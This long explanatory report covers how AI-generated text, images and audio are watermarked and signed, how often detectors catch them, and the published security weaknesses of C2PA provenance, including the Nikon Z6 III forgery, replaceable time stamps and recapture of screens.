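OpenAI has published some detection rates for its text watermark, all at a false-positive rate of 1%. In psychology writing, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Editing lowers these rates a lot, as the title indicates. OpenAI also tested translations of the same 500 prompts in all 24 official EU languages. It reported rates from 69.0% for Spanish to 42.2% for Romanian, before it strengthened the watermark in languages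 that scored below 60%.

A false-positive rate of 1% is useful for comparing watermarks but far too high for accusing anyone, because it would mean ten million false flags in a billion human texts. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but also miss more marked texts. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold to z = 4 would cut the detection rate for 200-token passages from 80% to about 20%. This rough estimate suggests that detecting most marked texts while avoiding false accusations would take passages a good deal longer than 200 tokens.

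### Why facts, code and corrections carry little signal

A watermark can only affect the text where the model has more than one reasonable choice. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's most famous book, where the word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica". Likewise, "2 + 2 =" has one good continuation.

The size of this effect depends on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the next token is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The weather sentence has about 1.65 bits, while a token that the model is 99.9% sure of has about 0.011. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee note that low-entropy tokens carry little of a watermark's signal. On average, a token can't supply more bits of evidence than its own entropy, because the key can determine only the part of the choice that would otherwise be random.

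This sets a minimum length for detectable text. A detector needs about 15 bits of evidence to reduce the chance of a coincidental match to one in 30,000. Even a perfect watermark would need about ten words as unpredictable as the one in the weather sentence, or about 1,300 near-certain tokens. Real watermarks provide less evidence per token, so they need more text.

Code usually has to be exact, so it carries less of a watermark than prose, though programmers' comments allow more freedom in wording. OpenAI found much lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. The EU's code of practice takes account of this and, according to OpenAI, doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

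Light proofreading leaves almost no trace either. Suppose the flood photographer also writes a 600-token report and asks Claude to fix only the grammar, and Claude replaces 12 tokens. If 64% of the replacements are green, the count in the green-list test will be about two higher than expected by chance. The standard deviation for 600 tokens is about 12, so nobody could detect that increase. If Claude had written the whole report, the z-score would be almost 7.

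A translation is different because Claude chooses every word. A reporter who writes an article in Ukrainian and has Claude translate it will get English text with a full-strength watermark, although the facts and the argument are hers. This marking goes beyond what the law requires, since the Commission's final guidelines exempt translation. A positive result shows only that Claude probably chose much of the wording. Anthropic states that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press officers who use Claude to translate or tidy their own drafts could end up with an AI signature in the text.

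### Pictures and sound

Pictures offer far more room for a watermark. In a simple textbook method, software uses a secret key to assign each pixel a plus or a minus. It then brightens the plus pixels by one step out of 255 and darkens the minus pixels by the same amount. To detect the mark, it subtracts the total brightness of the minus pixels from that of the plus pixels. In an unmarked picture, the difference should be near zero.

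The test score is z = a√N/s, where a is the size of each brightness change in steps, N is the number of pixels and s is the typical variation in their brightness. A one-step change in a picture of a million pixels with a typical variation of 40 steps gives z = 1 × 1,000/40 = 25. A text watermark that scored z = 4 on 200 tokens would need nearly 8,000 tokens to reach the same score. If someone cropped away nine tenths of the picture, the rest would still score almost 8, provided that the detector could line it up with the key.

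SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One network adds changes suited to each picture, and another learns to find them after ordinary edits such as cropping and compression. For sound, the software hides the watermark in a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies over time, and then converts the spectrogram back into audio. OpenAI recommends testing clips 10 to 60 seconds long, because very short clips have the same problem as very short texts.

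### What the companies mark and who can check it

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) records that the company added SynthID watermarks on 19 May 2026 through a partnership with Google and extended them to audio in July. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced textGrain for ChatGPT users in the EU. Outside the EU, textGrain is off unless a business using OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) turns it on.

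Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has not yet found a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 and many earlier ones. Text from one older model, Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the mark reliably if a programmer changes the temperature or similar settings, because these control the random draw that the watermark depends on.

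| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text | textGrain, by default only in the EU | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide |
| Images | Content Credentials and SynthID | Content Credentials |
| Audio | SynthID | – |
| Open to the public | Checker for images, audio and PDFs | Checker for Content Credentials in files |
| Access to the text detector | Approved research institutions | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some others |

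Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public checker. Developers can run the same checks through an API, which reports separately on the signed record, called a manifest, and the watermark. A sample result in *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, shows a trusted manifest but no watermark. Under the guide, a manifest from OpenAI counts as detected if it is either "trusted" or merely "valid", so careful users will want to look for "trusted".

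Ordinary readers can't check text in this way. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives, according to Rijo. A newspaper that suspects a machine wrote a reader's letter could apply to Anthropic, which lists media organisations as eligible, but OpenAI's text programme is for research and academic institutions.

Each company also has its own key, and Anthropic notes that its detector can't recognise text from another company's AI. The newspaper would therefore need a detector from every major provider, and each one would add false positives. If it ran ten detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag almost one human letter in ten.

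### What a copy keeps and what a missing mark means

The strongest argument for watermarks is that they survive copying. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a flood that never happened, then posts a screenshot of it. The screenshot lacks the original's manifest, but its pixels are nearly the same, so the SynthID pattern may well still be there. Similarly, when someone pastes Claude's answer into an email, the watermark goes with it because it is entirely in the words.

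A watermark also doesn't need support from every program along the way. Japan's broadcast signal can't carry C2PA data, for example, but it does carry the picture and any watermark strong enough to survive the compression. A watermark has little room for data, so OpenAI uses both a watermark and a C2PA manifest on images. The manifest can supply the details, and the watermark can still show where the picture came from if the manifest is lost.

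All this helps only when a detector finds a mark. Anthropic warns that a text with no mark may still have been made with AI. The text may be too short or too heavily edited, or it may come from a model that Anthropic hadn't yet begun to mark. It may also come from another company's system, or from a free model without a watermark running on somebody's own computer.

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 essays, 400 of them machine-written. Half of those come from a model that marks its text and half from models that don't. Her detector finds 80% of the marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It will flag 160 machine-written essays and 6 human ones, so a flagged essay is machine-written about 96% of the time. But 240 of the 834 essays it doesn't flag are also machine-written, so an unflagged essay has only a 71% chance of being human work, up from 60% before the test.

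The same problem affects the photographer in the flooded high street. If somebody accuses her of faking the flood, she can show that detectors find no watermark in her picture, but her accuser can reply that she used a generator that doesn't add one.

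## The case for trusting sources rather than files

A third camp argues that people should start with who is making a claim. Suppose someone accuses the photographer of faking the flood. A signature can show which camera took the picture, and a watermark test that finds nothing can make it less likely that a few image generators produced it, but neither shows whether the high street really flooded, as the caption claims. A report from a local newspaper he trusts gives the accuser a reason to believe in the flood, but a matching hash is unlikely to change his mind if he distrusts the newspaper.

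A post on the security blog flyingpenguin, *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain't Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, warns that "Signed content can still deceive". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wants platforms to "surface credibility signals about who's posting", according to TechSpot's *Instagram CEO says in the age of AI, you can't assume what you see online is real*. The blog post still recommends making C2PA the default in cameras and phones, and Mosseri also wants to label AI content and verify authentic content. But even with these measures, a reader may not know whom to believe.

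### Real pictures with false captions

If a burst water main floods ten metres of road, a photographer can make it look like a flooded town by crouching low and keeping the dry pavement out of the frame. Her camera will sign that picture like any other, and everything in the manifest will be accurate. The same would be true of a scene she had staged with actors.

Editing can mislead too. *Who took this photo?*, an essay from the technology co-operative Hypha, warns of a world of "signed (mis)information". In its example, a politician sets out an opponent's argument in order to refute it, and a verified account shares only a 15-second clip. The footage is authentic and signed, and C2PA editing software could record that somebody trimmed it, but not that the cut reversed its meaning. The record may also be vague about the edits. For *C2PA Investigations* (2025), the software developer Tim Bray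 cropped, dehazed and sharpened a photograph in Adobe Lightroom. Other parts of the signed record impressed him, but he found the program's description of his edits "relatively content-free".

Real footage with a false caption is the most common kind of visual misinformation that users report on X. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied about 150,000 posts that had attracted Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write for misleading posts. The notes dated from January 2021 to January 2026. Keyword searches and an AI model sorted the posts:

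| | Real but miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Videos | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |

The researchers checked 600 of these labels by hand and agreed with 87% to 95% of them, depending on the category. However, a note is only a volunteer's opinion, and fewer than four in ten posts in any category had a note that raters reached a consensus on. Volunteers also can't write notes about fakes nobody notices, so the AI share may be too low.

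AI-generated content is also becoming more common in fact-checked claims. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) found that it was rare until spring 2023. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 2,189 claims that 41 organisations checked, with data from January to March 2026. It lists 616 cases of old or out-of-context media and 503 cases of AI-generated images, AI-generated videos and deepfakes. An AI model assigned these categories and the sample favours English, but the gap is much narrower than in the X data.

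Other counts put the AI share of all fact checks between about a seventh and a quarter. Members of a European fact-checking network published 1,361 articles in June 2026, and 210 of them (15%) concerned AI-made or AI-manipulated content, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* that the share for the British charity Full Fact was 24% between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. That figure includes suspected cases, and only 33 of the 112 articles they analysed stated unequivocally that AI was involved. They also warn that fact-checkers choose claims worth checking, so their output isn't a random sample of what people see.

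These counts also don't measure influence. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images were about 1.6 times as common among the most viral 1% of image posts as among image posts overall, while miscaptioned images were slightly less common there. But Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of their 112 cases had little or no potential to cause harm. Barbara Whitaker, verification editor at the news agency AP, saw an increase in false AI visuals during the 2026 war in Iran, but told Digiday that most were easily recognised "AI slop" (*The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*).

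The sceptics' first argument therefore has good evidence, but it proves less than it seems to, because signatures can help with some false captions. In June 2026, people shared videos that supposedly showed protests in Albania against a Jared Kushner property project. A fact check linked by EDMO found that the footage showed football fans gathering in Poland and Spain. A signed time and place could have exposed the error if the original cameras had recorded them, the platforms had kept the records and somebody had looked. About half of ImageWhisperer's 616 cases were old media in a new context, where a signed date might be enough. A signed time and place wouldn't help with the burst water main, because both would be correct.

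### Text has no sensor

A camera's signature is useful evidence because the camera signs a measurement of the light that reached its sensor. An essay has no equivalent measurement. A keyboard can record which keys someone pressed, but a person retyping a chatbot's answer presses the same keys as a person who thought of the words herself.

More surveillance of writers wouldn't fully establish who composed a text. Software could record pauses and deletions, but a patient cheat could fake them or have a program do it. Even a signed video of someone writing by hand would show only that they wrote the words down, since they could have memorised the text or be taking dictation through an earpiece.

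Anyone with a signing key can sign a chatbot's essay, and the signature will verify. A watermark might reveal the chatbot's involvement if its maker uses one and the text is long enough, but Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark. They add that C2PA can attach signed records to text only in formats that hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. If someone copies a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email, the signature is not copied with it.

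This is a large gap, because much misinformation is text, which better cameras do nothing to address. Fabricated text claims were the largest category in ImageWhisperer's sample, with 567 of the 2,189 claims.

A signature on text can still identify someone who accepts responsibility for it. If a columnist signs her column, readers know whom to blame when it is wrong. Whether that deters her from signing a machine's work as her own depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Certifiers of human authorship have to look for evidence outside the text.

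### How reputation makes honesty pay

Suppose a false front-page story would earn a newspaper an extra £50,000. If there is a one-in-five chance that somebody exposes it, and exposure would cost the paper £1 million in lost subscriptions, the expected loss is £200,000 and the lie doesn't pay. A lie pays only if the gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure. An account opened this morning has no subscribers to lose, so almost any gain would make lying profitable.

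Corrections help readers judge whether to trust a source. A newspaper that prints one admits its mistake under its own name, and over the years readers can see how often it makes mistakes and whether it admits them. An anonymous poster can simply delete the post or the account. In advice on fake images from the Iran war, the American fact-checking site PolitiFact quotes an expert who has watched accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis. Many accounts that spread misinformation on X also have blue check marks and "news" in their names, so readers should check whether such an account belongs to an official body or a credible organisation.

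Individuals can build up the same kind of credit. TechRadar's *AI Slop won in 2025* describes a professional photographer, Bovis, whose work the writer has followed for years. The writer has seen hundreds of his pictures, knows his background and believes that new ones come from his cameras. No manifest is involved. (The writer nevertheless wants a shared technical standard for identifying human-made posts, presumably because nobody can follow every photographer for years.)

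Professional fact-checkers also rely heavily on sources. ImageWhisperer classified 1,268 of the claims in its sample as debunked mainly by source verification, and only 274 by AI detection tools. The difference partly reflects the kinds of claims in the sample, since a detector can't check an invented quotation. But even for pictures, detectors are becoming less dependable. Chrysidis and colleagues tested one called RINE, which caught about 75% of AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025.

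Reputation deters lying only if readers find out about the lies and care. A partisan site may gain subscribers by publishing false stories that its readers enjoy, and those readers would say they trust it. A careful newspaper can also make an honest mistake about a stranger's photograph, and the error then spreads further because readers trust the newspaper.

### Protecting a publisher's name

A good reputation also attracts impersonators. EDMO links to a fact check of a false claim that the BBC had reported 70,000 French mercenaries fighting in Ukraine. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe an audio clip, with unnatural pauses, in which a supposed newsreader reports a story about Prince William and the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan. Fakes like these exploit a broadcaster's reputation and damage it. Telling people to trust the BBC makes them more effective, unless people can tell what the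 BBC actually published.

If a broadcaster signs each clip under its own certificate, a forger can copy the logo, the studio and the newsreader's voice, but not the signature. Young and colleagues list protection from impersonation among the benefits of signing, and say that signing can help people tell trusted sources from bots. This protection works as well for text as for video if the format can carry a signature, because readers only need to know who published the words.

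A forger will usually leave his clip unsigned, though, so viewers have to notice the missing signature. Its absence is stronger evidence of forgery when more genuine clips arrive with their signatures intact. For example, 50 of 1,000 clips with a broadcaster's logo might be fake. If the broadcaster signs all its clips and 95% of the signatures survive social media, about 48 genuine clips will arrive unsigned along with the 50 fakes, so an unsigned clip is fake about half the time. If only 10% survive, 855 genuine clips will arrive unsigned, and an unsigned clip is fake about one time in 18. The chance was already one in 20 before the viewer checked for a signature, so the check added almost no information.

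A sceptic could reasonably advise people to check the broadcaster's website instead, but this relies on the same technology, because browsers check websites' certificates. Publisher signatures would extend that check to clips that people come across elsewhere. A signature can't show that the publisher deserves trust, since a propaganda outlet can sign its videos too.

### The eyewitness nobody knows

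Reputation works badly for a passer-by who films something important only once. She has no record of honest work and no subscribers to lose, so to a stranger online she looks the same as an account opened this morning. Gregory and his colleagues at WITNESS built their capture tools for people in this position.

A newspaper can lend its reputation to an unknown witness by checking her video and publishing it. An editor who has never heard of her can start with the signed record from her phone. If the device was secure, the record is evidence that a real camera captured the scene within a certain period. He can then compare the video with rainfall records and other people's pictures, and call somebody who lives on the street. He still has to find out whether she framed the scene honestly, but it is much less likely that she generated the video.

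Some witnesses can't give their names. If people only believed sources they could identify, a photographer in a conflict zone might have to choose between staying safe and being believed. Apple's shared signature lets her avoid that choice, but anyone who doubts her photo then has to trust Apple, which has its own reputation to lose.

### Facts, and what "trust" should mean

Better data could settle part of this dispute by showing what share of misleading pictures are real footage, which current samples measure poorly, and how many false captions a signed date would expose. For now, the evidence favours the sceptics on how common miscaptioning is, though it may favour them less as more fakes come from generators. Their argument is weaker if they conclude that files hardly matter, because readers online often can't tell who the source is without some check on the file.

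The remaining disagreement is about what it means to trust a picture. Engineers usually try to reduce the number of people and programs that a viewer has to rely on, which is why Apple moved signing into the sensor. To the sceptics, trust means relying on someone who will answer for a mistake, so taking people out of the chain removes what makes a claim credible. An essay in Kaptur, a visual technology magazine, argues that photographs once seemed to free viewers from deciding whom to believe. It says "Provenance reinstates the testifier" and presents the viewer's new dependence on credentials as a surrender.

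One photograph of the flood might be anonymous but have a valid Apple signature, while another is unsigned but comes from a newspaper with a long record of accuracy. Two people could agree on how likely each picture is to be false and still disagree about which deserves more trust, because only the newspaper will print a correction if it is wrong, and no survey of fact checks can resolve that disagreement. In practice, the choice depends on who is asking, since an editor with a stranger's video has to begin with the file, while a newspaper's regular reader can usually begin with the newspaper.

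## Whether signed records can be forged or made to mislead

A forger doesn't need to break the signature scheme if he can get a genuine camera to sign the wrong picture. In 2025 a photographer found a camera with this flaw.

### The camera that signed a flying pug

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week Adam Horshack, who owned one, had made it sign a picture it hadn't taken. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how he used two Z6 IIIs, only one of which could sign. He photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with the camera that couldn't sign, then moved the memory card to the one that could. There he used the multiple exposure feature to overlay the graphic with a second picture, taken with the lens cap on. A black frame adds nothing to an overlay, so the result was the graphic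 alone, with a Nikon signature. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) put the fault down to the multiple exposure feature, which could combine signed and unsigned pictures into one signed file. Horshack then wrote a program to convert ordinary image files into Nikon's raw format. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* carries his account of the result: the camera signed a digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. (The colours were wrong, because he hadn't finished the conversion software.)

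The suspension blocked new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Later that month Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the camera. If the flood photographer had been using a Z6 III that week, her real pictures would have lost their credentials, as the fake picture of the pug did.

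Checking tools still accepted the forgeries after Nikon revoked the certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available tools could check for revoked certificates but didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of one tool to run the check by default, and said Nikon had done everything it could.

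Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they ran Horshack's AI picture through two validators that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

### What the security analysis tested

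The Nikon test was a small part of what Golaszewski and colleagues call the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined version 2.2 of the standard, some validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme.

They also carried out a formal analysis. This means writing a protocol's steps as a precise model, then using software to search every way a run could go if an attacker can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. If the camera and the validator can both finish a run correctly but disagree about something, such as the time of signing, the search should find an example. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* had previously applied such methods to TLS, the protocol that protects web connections.

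Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Another, Edward Zieglar, works at the US National Security Agency, though the NSA (2025) has also co-written guidance explaining Content Credentials. Neal Krawetz, of the forensics firm Hacker Factor, has the clearest stake in the outcome. He developed a rival signing scheme called SEAL, and the software engineer Goedecke describes him as apparently having led the opposition to C2PA. That is a reason to read the paper's conclusions with care, but other people can repeat its tests on the same files.

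C2PA claims to meet only two security goals. The team added three more that it considers essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | Set by | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect changes to the manifest | C2PA | Fails if a validator accepts a revoked certificate |
| Validators detect changes to the bytes the hash covers | C2PA | Fails for the same reason |
| Signer and validator agree on the time stamp | The team | An attacker can replace the time stamp |
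| Conforming validators agree with each other | The team | They sometimes give opposite answers |
| Validators detect a change to any byte | The team | An attacker can alter the bytes left out of the hash |

The paper concludes that C2PA meets none of the five goals, but in a formal analysis one successful attack is enough to fail a goal. The attack on each of C2PA's own two goals requires a compromised key, so a forger without one still can't retouch the water in the flood photograph unnoticed.

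Keys do get compromised, as Nikon's case shows, so ignoring revocation is a serious defect in a validator. For privacy reasons, C2PA made checking for revocation optional. Validators that do check must ask an online service about the particular certificate, and may not use downloaded lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues would make the check compulsory and argue that lists protect privacy better. A validator that downloads the whole list doesn't have to reveal which picture it is checking. Apple already does something similar. The company says the final check uses lists stored on the viewer's own device (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Apple's Verified Photography System*).

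### Dates and places that can change

In C2PA, the camera signs the picture, and a time-stamping authority then stamps the camera's signature. The data the camera signed doesn't refer to the stamp, so an attacker can remove the stamp and attach another. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a picture, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

An honest authority won't backdate a timestamp, so replacing the timestamp can only make a picture look newer. Someone could use this to pass off a photo of last year's flood as one taken this morning, provided the signing certificate is still valid. The team suggests including a signed time among the statements that the camera signs. Apple does this with its first time token, which the sensor signs together with the picture.

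The location in a signed photo can sometimes be forged without breaking the signature. C2PA lets a signer leave some bytes out of the hash, partly so that a photographer can later delete her location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS data, which means anyone can also rewrite it. Golaszewski and colleagues gave a Pixel picture a false location, and a conforming validator, ProofMode Verify, displayed it. This weakens one of the better arguments for signing. A recorded location can expose a false caption, such as one that described Polish and Spanish football fans as Albanian protesters, but only if the signature covers the location. A separate signature on the location would let the photographer remove it while preventing anyone from changing it undetected.

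Leaving bytes out of the hash can also make a picture look older than it is, because those bytes can change after the hash is time-stamped. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, the security researcher David Buchanan (2026) published a signed image of the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August 2026, with a time stamp from hours before the draw. He did this without attacking the time-stamping authority, which had stamped a real hash at the time shown.

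Signed records can fail verification even when no one has tampered with them. Arizona's Secretary of State signed an image in a pilot project, and it passed the usual checks in January 2025. A year later the same file failed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, longer than this file kept passing. C2PA recommends time stamps and stored evidence of a certificate's status to prevent this, so the problem is mostly that signers don't have to add them.

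Validators contradict each other because manifests can lack information, such as the version of the standard they follow, and because the standard gives developers a lot of freedom in how to handle doubtful cases. The team found tools that disagreed about whether a file was valid and about whether AI had generated it. The conformance programme didn't catch this because it set no security requirements for validators and relied largely on what companies reported about their own products. A propagandist could exploit the disagreement by sharing a screenshot from whichever validator's result suited him.

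In version 2.3 of its standard, from January 2026, C2PA adopted some of the suggestions made by Golaszewski and colleagues, as did Google in the Pixel 10 Pro. The researchers say version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns. According to C2PA's own security guidance, the design aims to prevent unauthorised tampering with the content or the manifest, but does not protect against someone removing the manifest completely.

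### When the attacker owns the phone

Most computer security protects a device's owner from strangers, but a signing camera also has to keep its owner from deceiving other people, even though the owner can take it apart at leisure. Goedecke relays Krawetz's point that someone with a camera development kit can easily make a camera operate as if it were taking a picture.

Young and colleagues explain that most devices can use secure hardware to stop an attacker from copying a signing key, but have much weaker defences against a hostile program that uses the key on the device itself. Such a program can get a genuine signature for any file. They consider this especially hard to prevent on PCs, where the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. They are more hopeful about phones, because Android and iOS can detect when somebody has taken over the operating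 system and can report whether the signing app is running unmodified.

Seven months later, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture that a C2PA validator identified as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. YouTube also labelled one of his videos as captured with a camera, although it wasn't. He chose the Pixel because its app has the highest security level that C2PA currently defines. An attacker who gains full control of an Android phone can defeat the checks that the app relies on, and Buchanan reported that this was possible even on fully updated Pixels.

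Google can fix software flaws, although Buchanan thinks attackers now find them faster than the company can release patches. Flaws in the hardware are worse, because an update can't replace a chip. He concludes that signing on Android is broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. That is a fair judgement of phones people already own, but it doesn't rule out a better design for new ones. Apple's sensor signs the pixels before the operating system receives them, so taking over the operating system shouldn't be enough. (Apple published that design only in September 2026, so outsiders have had little time to attack it.)

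Limiting the damage from a forgery is also harder on some phones than on others. A Pixel signs every picture with a new key, so outsiders who spot one forgery can't tell which other pictures came from the same phone. Apple also hides this link from the public, but its revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took each picture, so it can still revoke all the pictures from one sensor together.

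A commenter under Schneier's post pointed out that revocation could itself be abused. Someone who wanted to discredit a journalist's pictures could compromise her phone and wait for Apple to revoke them all. If Apple could work out when the attack began, it could limit the damage by revoking only the pictures taken after that. Otherwise it would have to choose between leaving forgeries valid and revoking genuine pictures.

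### Photographing a screen

Even if the phone is perfectly secure, a forger can generate a picture of a flood, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor, a technique called recapture. The sensor, clock and signature all work properly, and the signed record is accurate because a real camera did receive that light at that time.

Recapture also works on real pictures. If somebody photographs a screen showing last year's flood, the new photo gets a genuine signature with today's date, and better time-stamping makes that date more convincing.

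Apple promises only that a reference image is "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", taken in a specific period. A photograph of a monitor fits that description. But Apple introduces the feature by describing the need to tell pictures of real events from synthetic ones, so a viewer who reads that introduction could easily expect more than Apple promises. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised photographs of screens as an objection when Apple announced the design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

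Apple's neural network checks whether the raw data look like they came from an Apple sensor. A photograph of a screen does come from an Apple sensor, so the check would catch it only if Apple also trained the network to recognise screens. The company hasn't said whether it did. Gregory notes that specialist capture apps have checked for recaptured screens for some time.

Photographs of screens can be detected because screens are flat, their pixel grids can interfere with the sensor's grid to produce wavy patterns, and they can't match the brightness of sunlight. Sony uses depth data to detect the flatness. But any such test returns a probability, and a forger can keep trying. If a test catches 95% of recaptured pictures and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts with different screens and angles has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Apple's running score for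 each sensor might catch the forger after a few failures, if the score takes screens into account. That limit doesn't apply to a forger who only has to pass a test on his own device.

A camera that hasn't been tampered with still records only the light that reaches its sensor, so its signature can't show whether the scene was real. Depth measurements and short videos taken from several angles would make a fake scene more expensive to build, but they wouldn't rule one out.

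### Making a true photograph look fake

Young and colleagues worry about attacks that make authentic content look synthetic, as well as the usual kind of forgery, which makes synthetic content look authentic. They call both "reversal" attacks.

In the main example, an attacker wants to discredit a real photograph of a flood. He opens it in an AI editing tool, uses generative fill to change a few pixels of pavement, and saves it. As intended, the tool adds a watermark and signs a manifest recording that AI modified part of the image. He then posts this copy. A simple checking tool reads the watermark and reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, which gives people who already doubted the flood an official-looking result to share.

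The result is misleading even though the manifest is unforged and every statement in it is true. Better cryptography would only make it look more authoritative. The same thing can happen by accident, since some photo apps use AI for minor touch-ups without the user realising it.

Young and colleagues would counter the attack by giving viewers more detail about the edit. They say a validator should show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that changed, so that a viewer can see that AI altered some pavement but not the water. They also want social media sites to keep the details of edits and let users download the full manifest. This should help journalists, but it will do less for the people the attacker wants to reach, who see only the words "AI modified" under a post.

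The photographer has a stronger defence if she signed the original, because she can publish it beside the attacker's copy and anyone can see that a camera's signature covers the untouched version. Young and colleagues regard a signature on the original as the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. They describe another reversal that a detector can't refute, in which someone feeds a real photograph to an image generator to get a close imitation, then uses the detector's correct verdict on the imitation to dispute the original.

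A forger can also remove the manifest and watermark from an AI image, sign it with a certificate stolen from a real device, and state that a camera took it. A validator will reject the image only after someone has noticed the theft, reported it and updated the list that the validator uses.

### Microsoft's remedy

Young and colleagues propose combining signatures with watermarks. An AI company would generate a picture and sign a manifest for it on the company's own secure servers. It would also store a copy of the manifest, which a validator could find through a watermark if the original went missing.

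The Microsoft team worked through 60 combinations of results, of which 20 justify high confidence. Public tools would show only those 20. The rest would go to forensic investigators, who can weigh a doubtful match against other evidence.

The figure of 20 in 60 counts combinations, not files, so the scheme wouldn't necessarily settle a third of real cases. It could settle far fewer, because the hash in the stored manifest must still match the file. The hash will match if a website drops the manifest but leaves the picture data unchanged. If the site recompresses the picture or a user takes a screenshot, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash won't match, and under the team's rule the public sees nothing.

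That rule is sensible if a misleading answer does more harm than no answer, but it means the scheme works worst on social media, where people most need it. The high-confidence results also assume that someone made and signed the picture in a secure online environment. Young and colleagues say that a conventional offline camera can't meet that standard without a secure enclave. They also expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

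### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Another gap in Microsoft's sequence is that the validator stops without checking for a watermark if the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches. Young and colleagues consider that check unnecessary.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, show that an AI-generated picture can carry a valid manifest that suggests ordinary human editing. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and added Pixel Seal, a watermark developed by Meta. They then signed the pictures with a manifest stating that a photo editor had edited them and omitting the field that would have disclosed AI. According to the paper, the C2PA standard permits this omission. The manifest and the watermark each passed their own check, even though the watermark identified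 the pictures as AI-generated.

They call this an "Integrity Clash" and propose running both checks and comparing the results. In their test, the joint check correctly classified all 3,500 images. The set included 500 images for each of the four combinations of manifest and watermark, plus 1,500 watermarked images that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

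The perfect score is less surprising than it looks. Pixel Seal hides 256 bits, and the researchers counted a watermark as present if at least three quarters of them (192) matched. In an unmarked picture, about 128 should match by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so a false match would be at least eight standard deviations above the average. The test also didn't include any attempts to remove the watermark. The researchers signed the files with certificates they had made themselves, so a validator using C2PA's list would label the files "valid" but not "trusted". To get a "trusted" result, a forger would need a listed product that signs such a manifest, or a compromised device like Horshack's camera.

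The experiment still suggests a check that validators could easily add, which is to compare the two results for consistency. The authors know of no deployed system that does this. OpenAI's checker reports the two results separately and leaves the user to compare them.

If a validator compared a file's signed record with its watermark, a contradiction would show that something was wrong, but not which of the two to believe. If an attacker can copy an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph, a validator that treats every contradiction as evidence of fakery would help discredit the photograph. A safer validator would report the conflict and leave a person to investigate.

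### What better engineering can fix

| Weakness | Repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Validators ignore revocation | Make the check compulsory | Forgeries that nobody has reported |
| Replaceable time stamps | Sign the time together with the picture | Old files, and recaptured pictures with new dates |
| Unprotected locations | Sign them separately | False location signals fed to the device |
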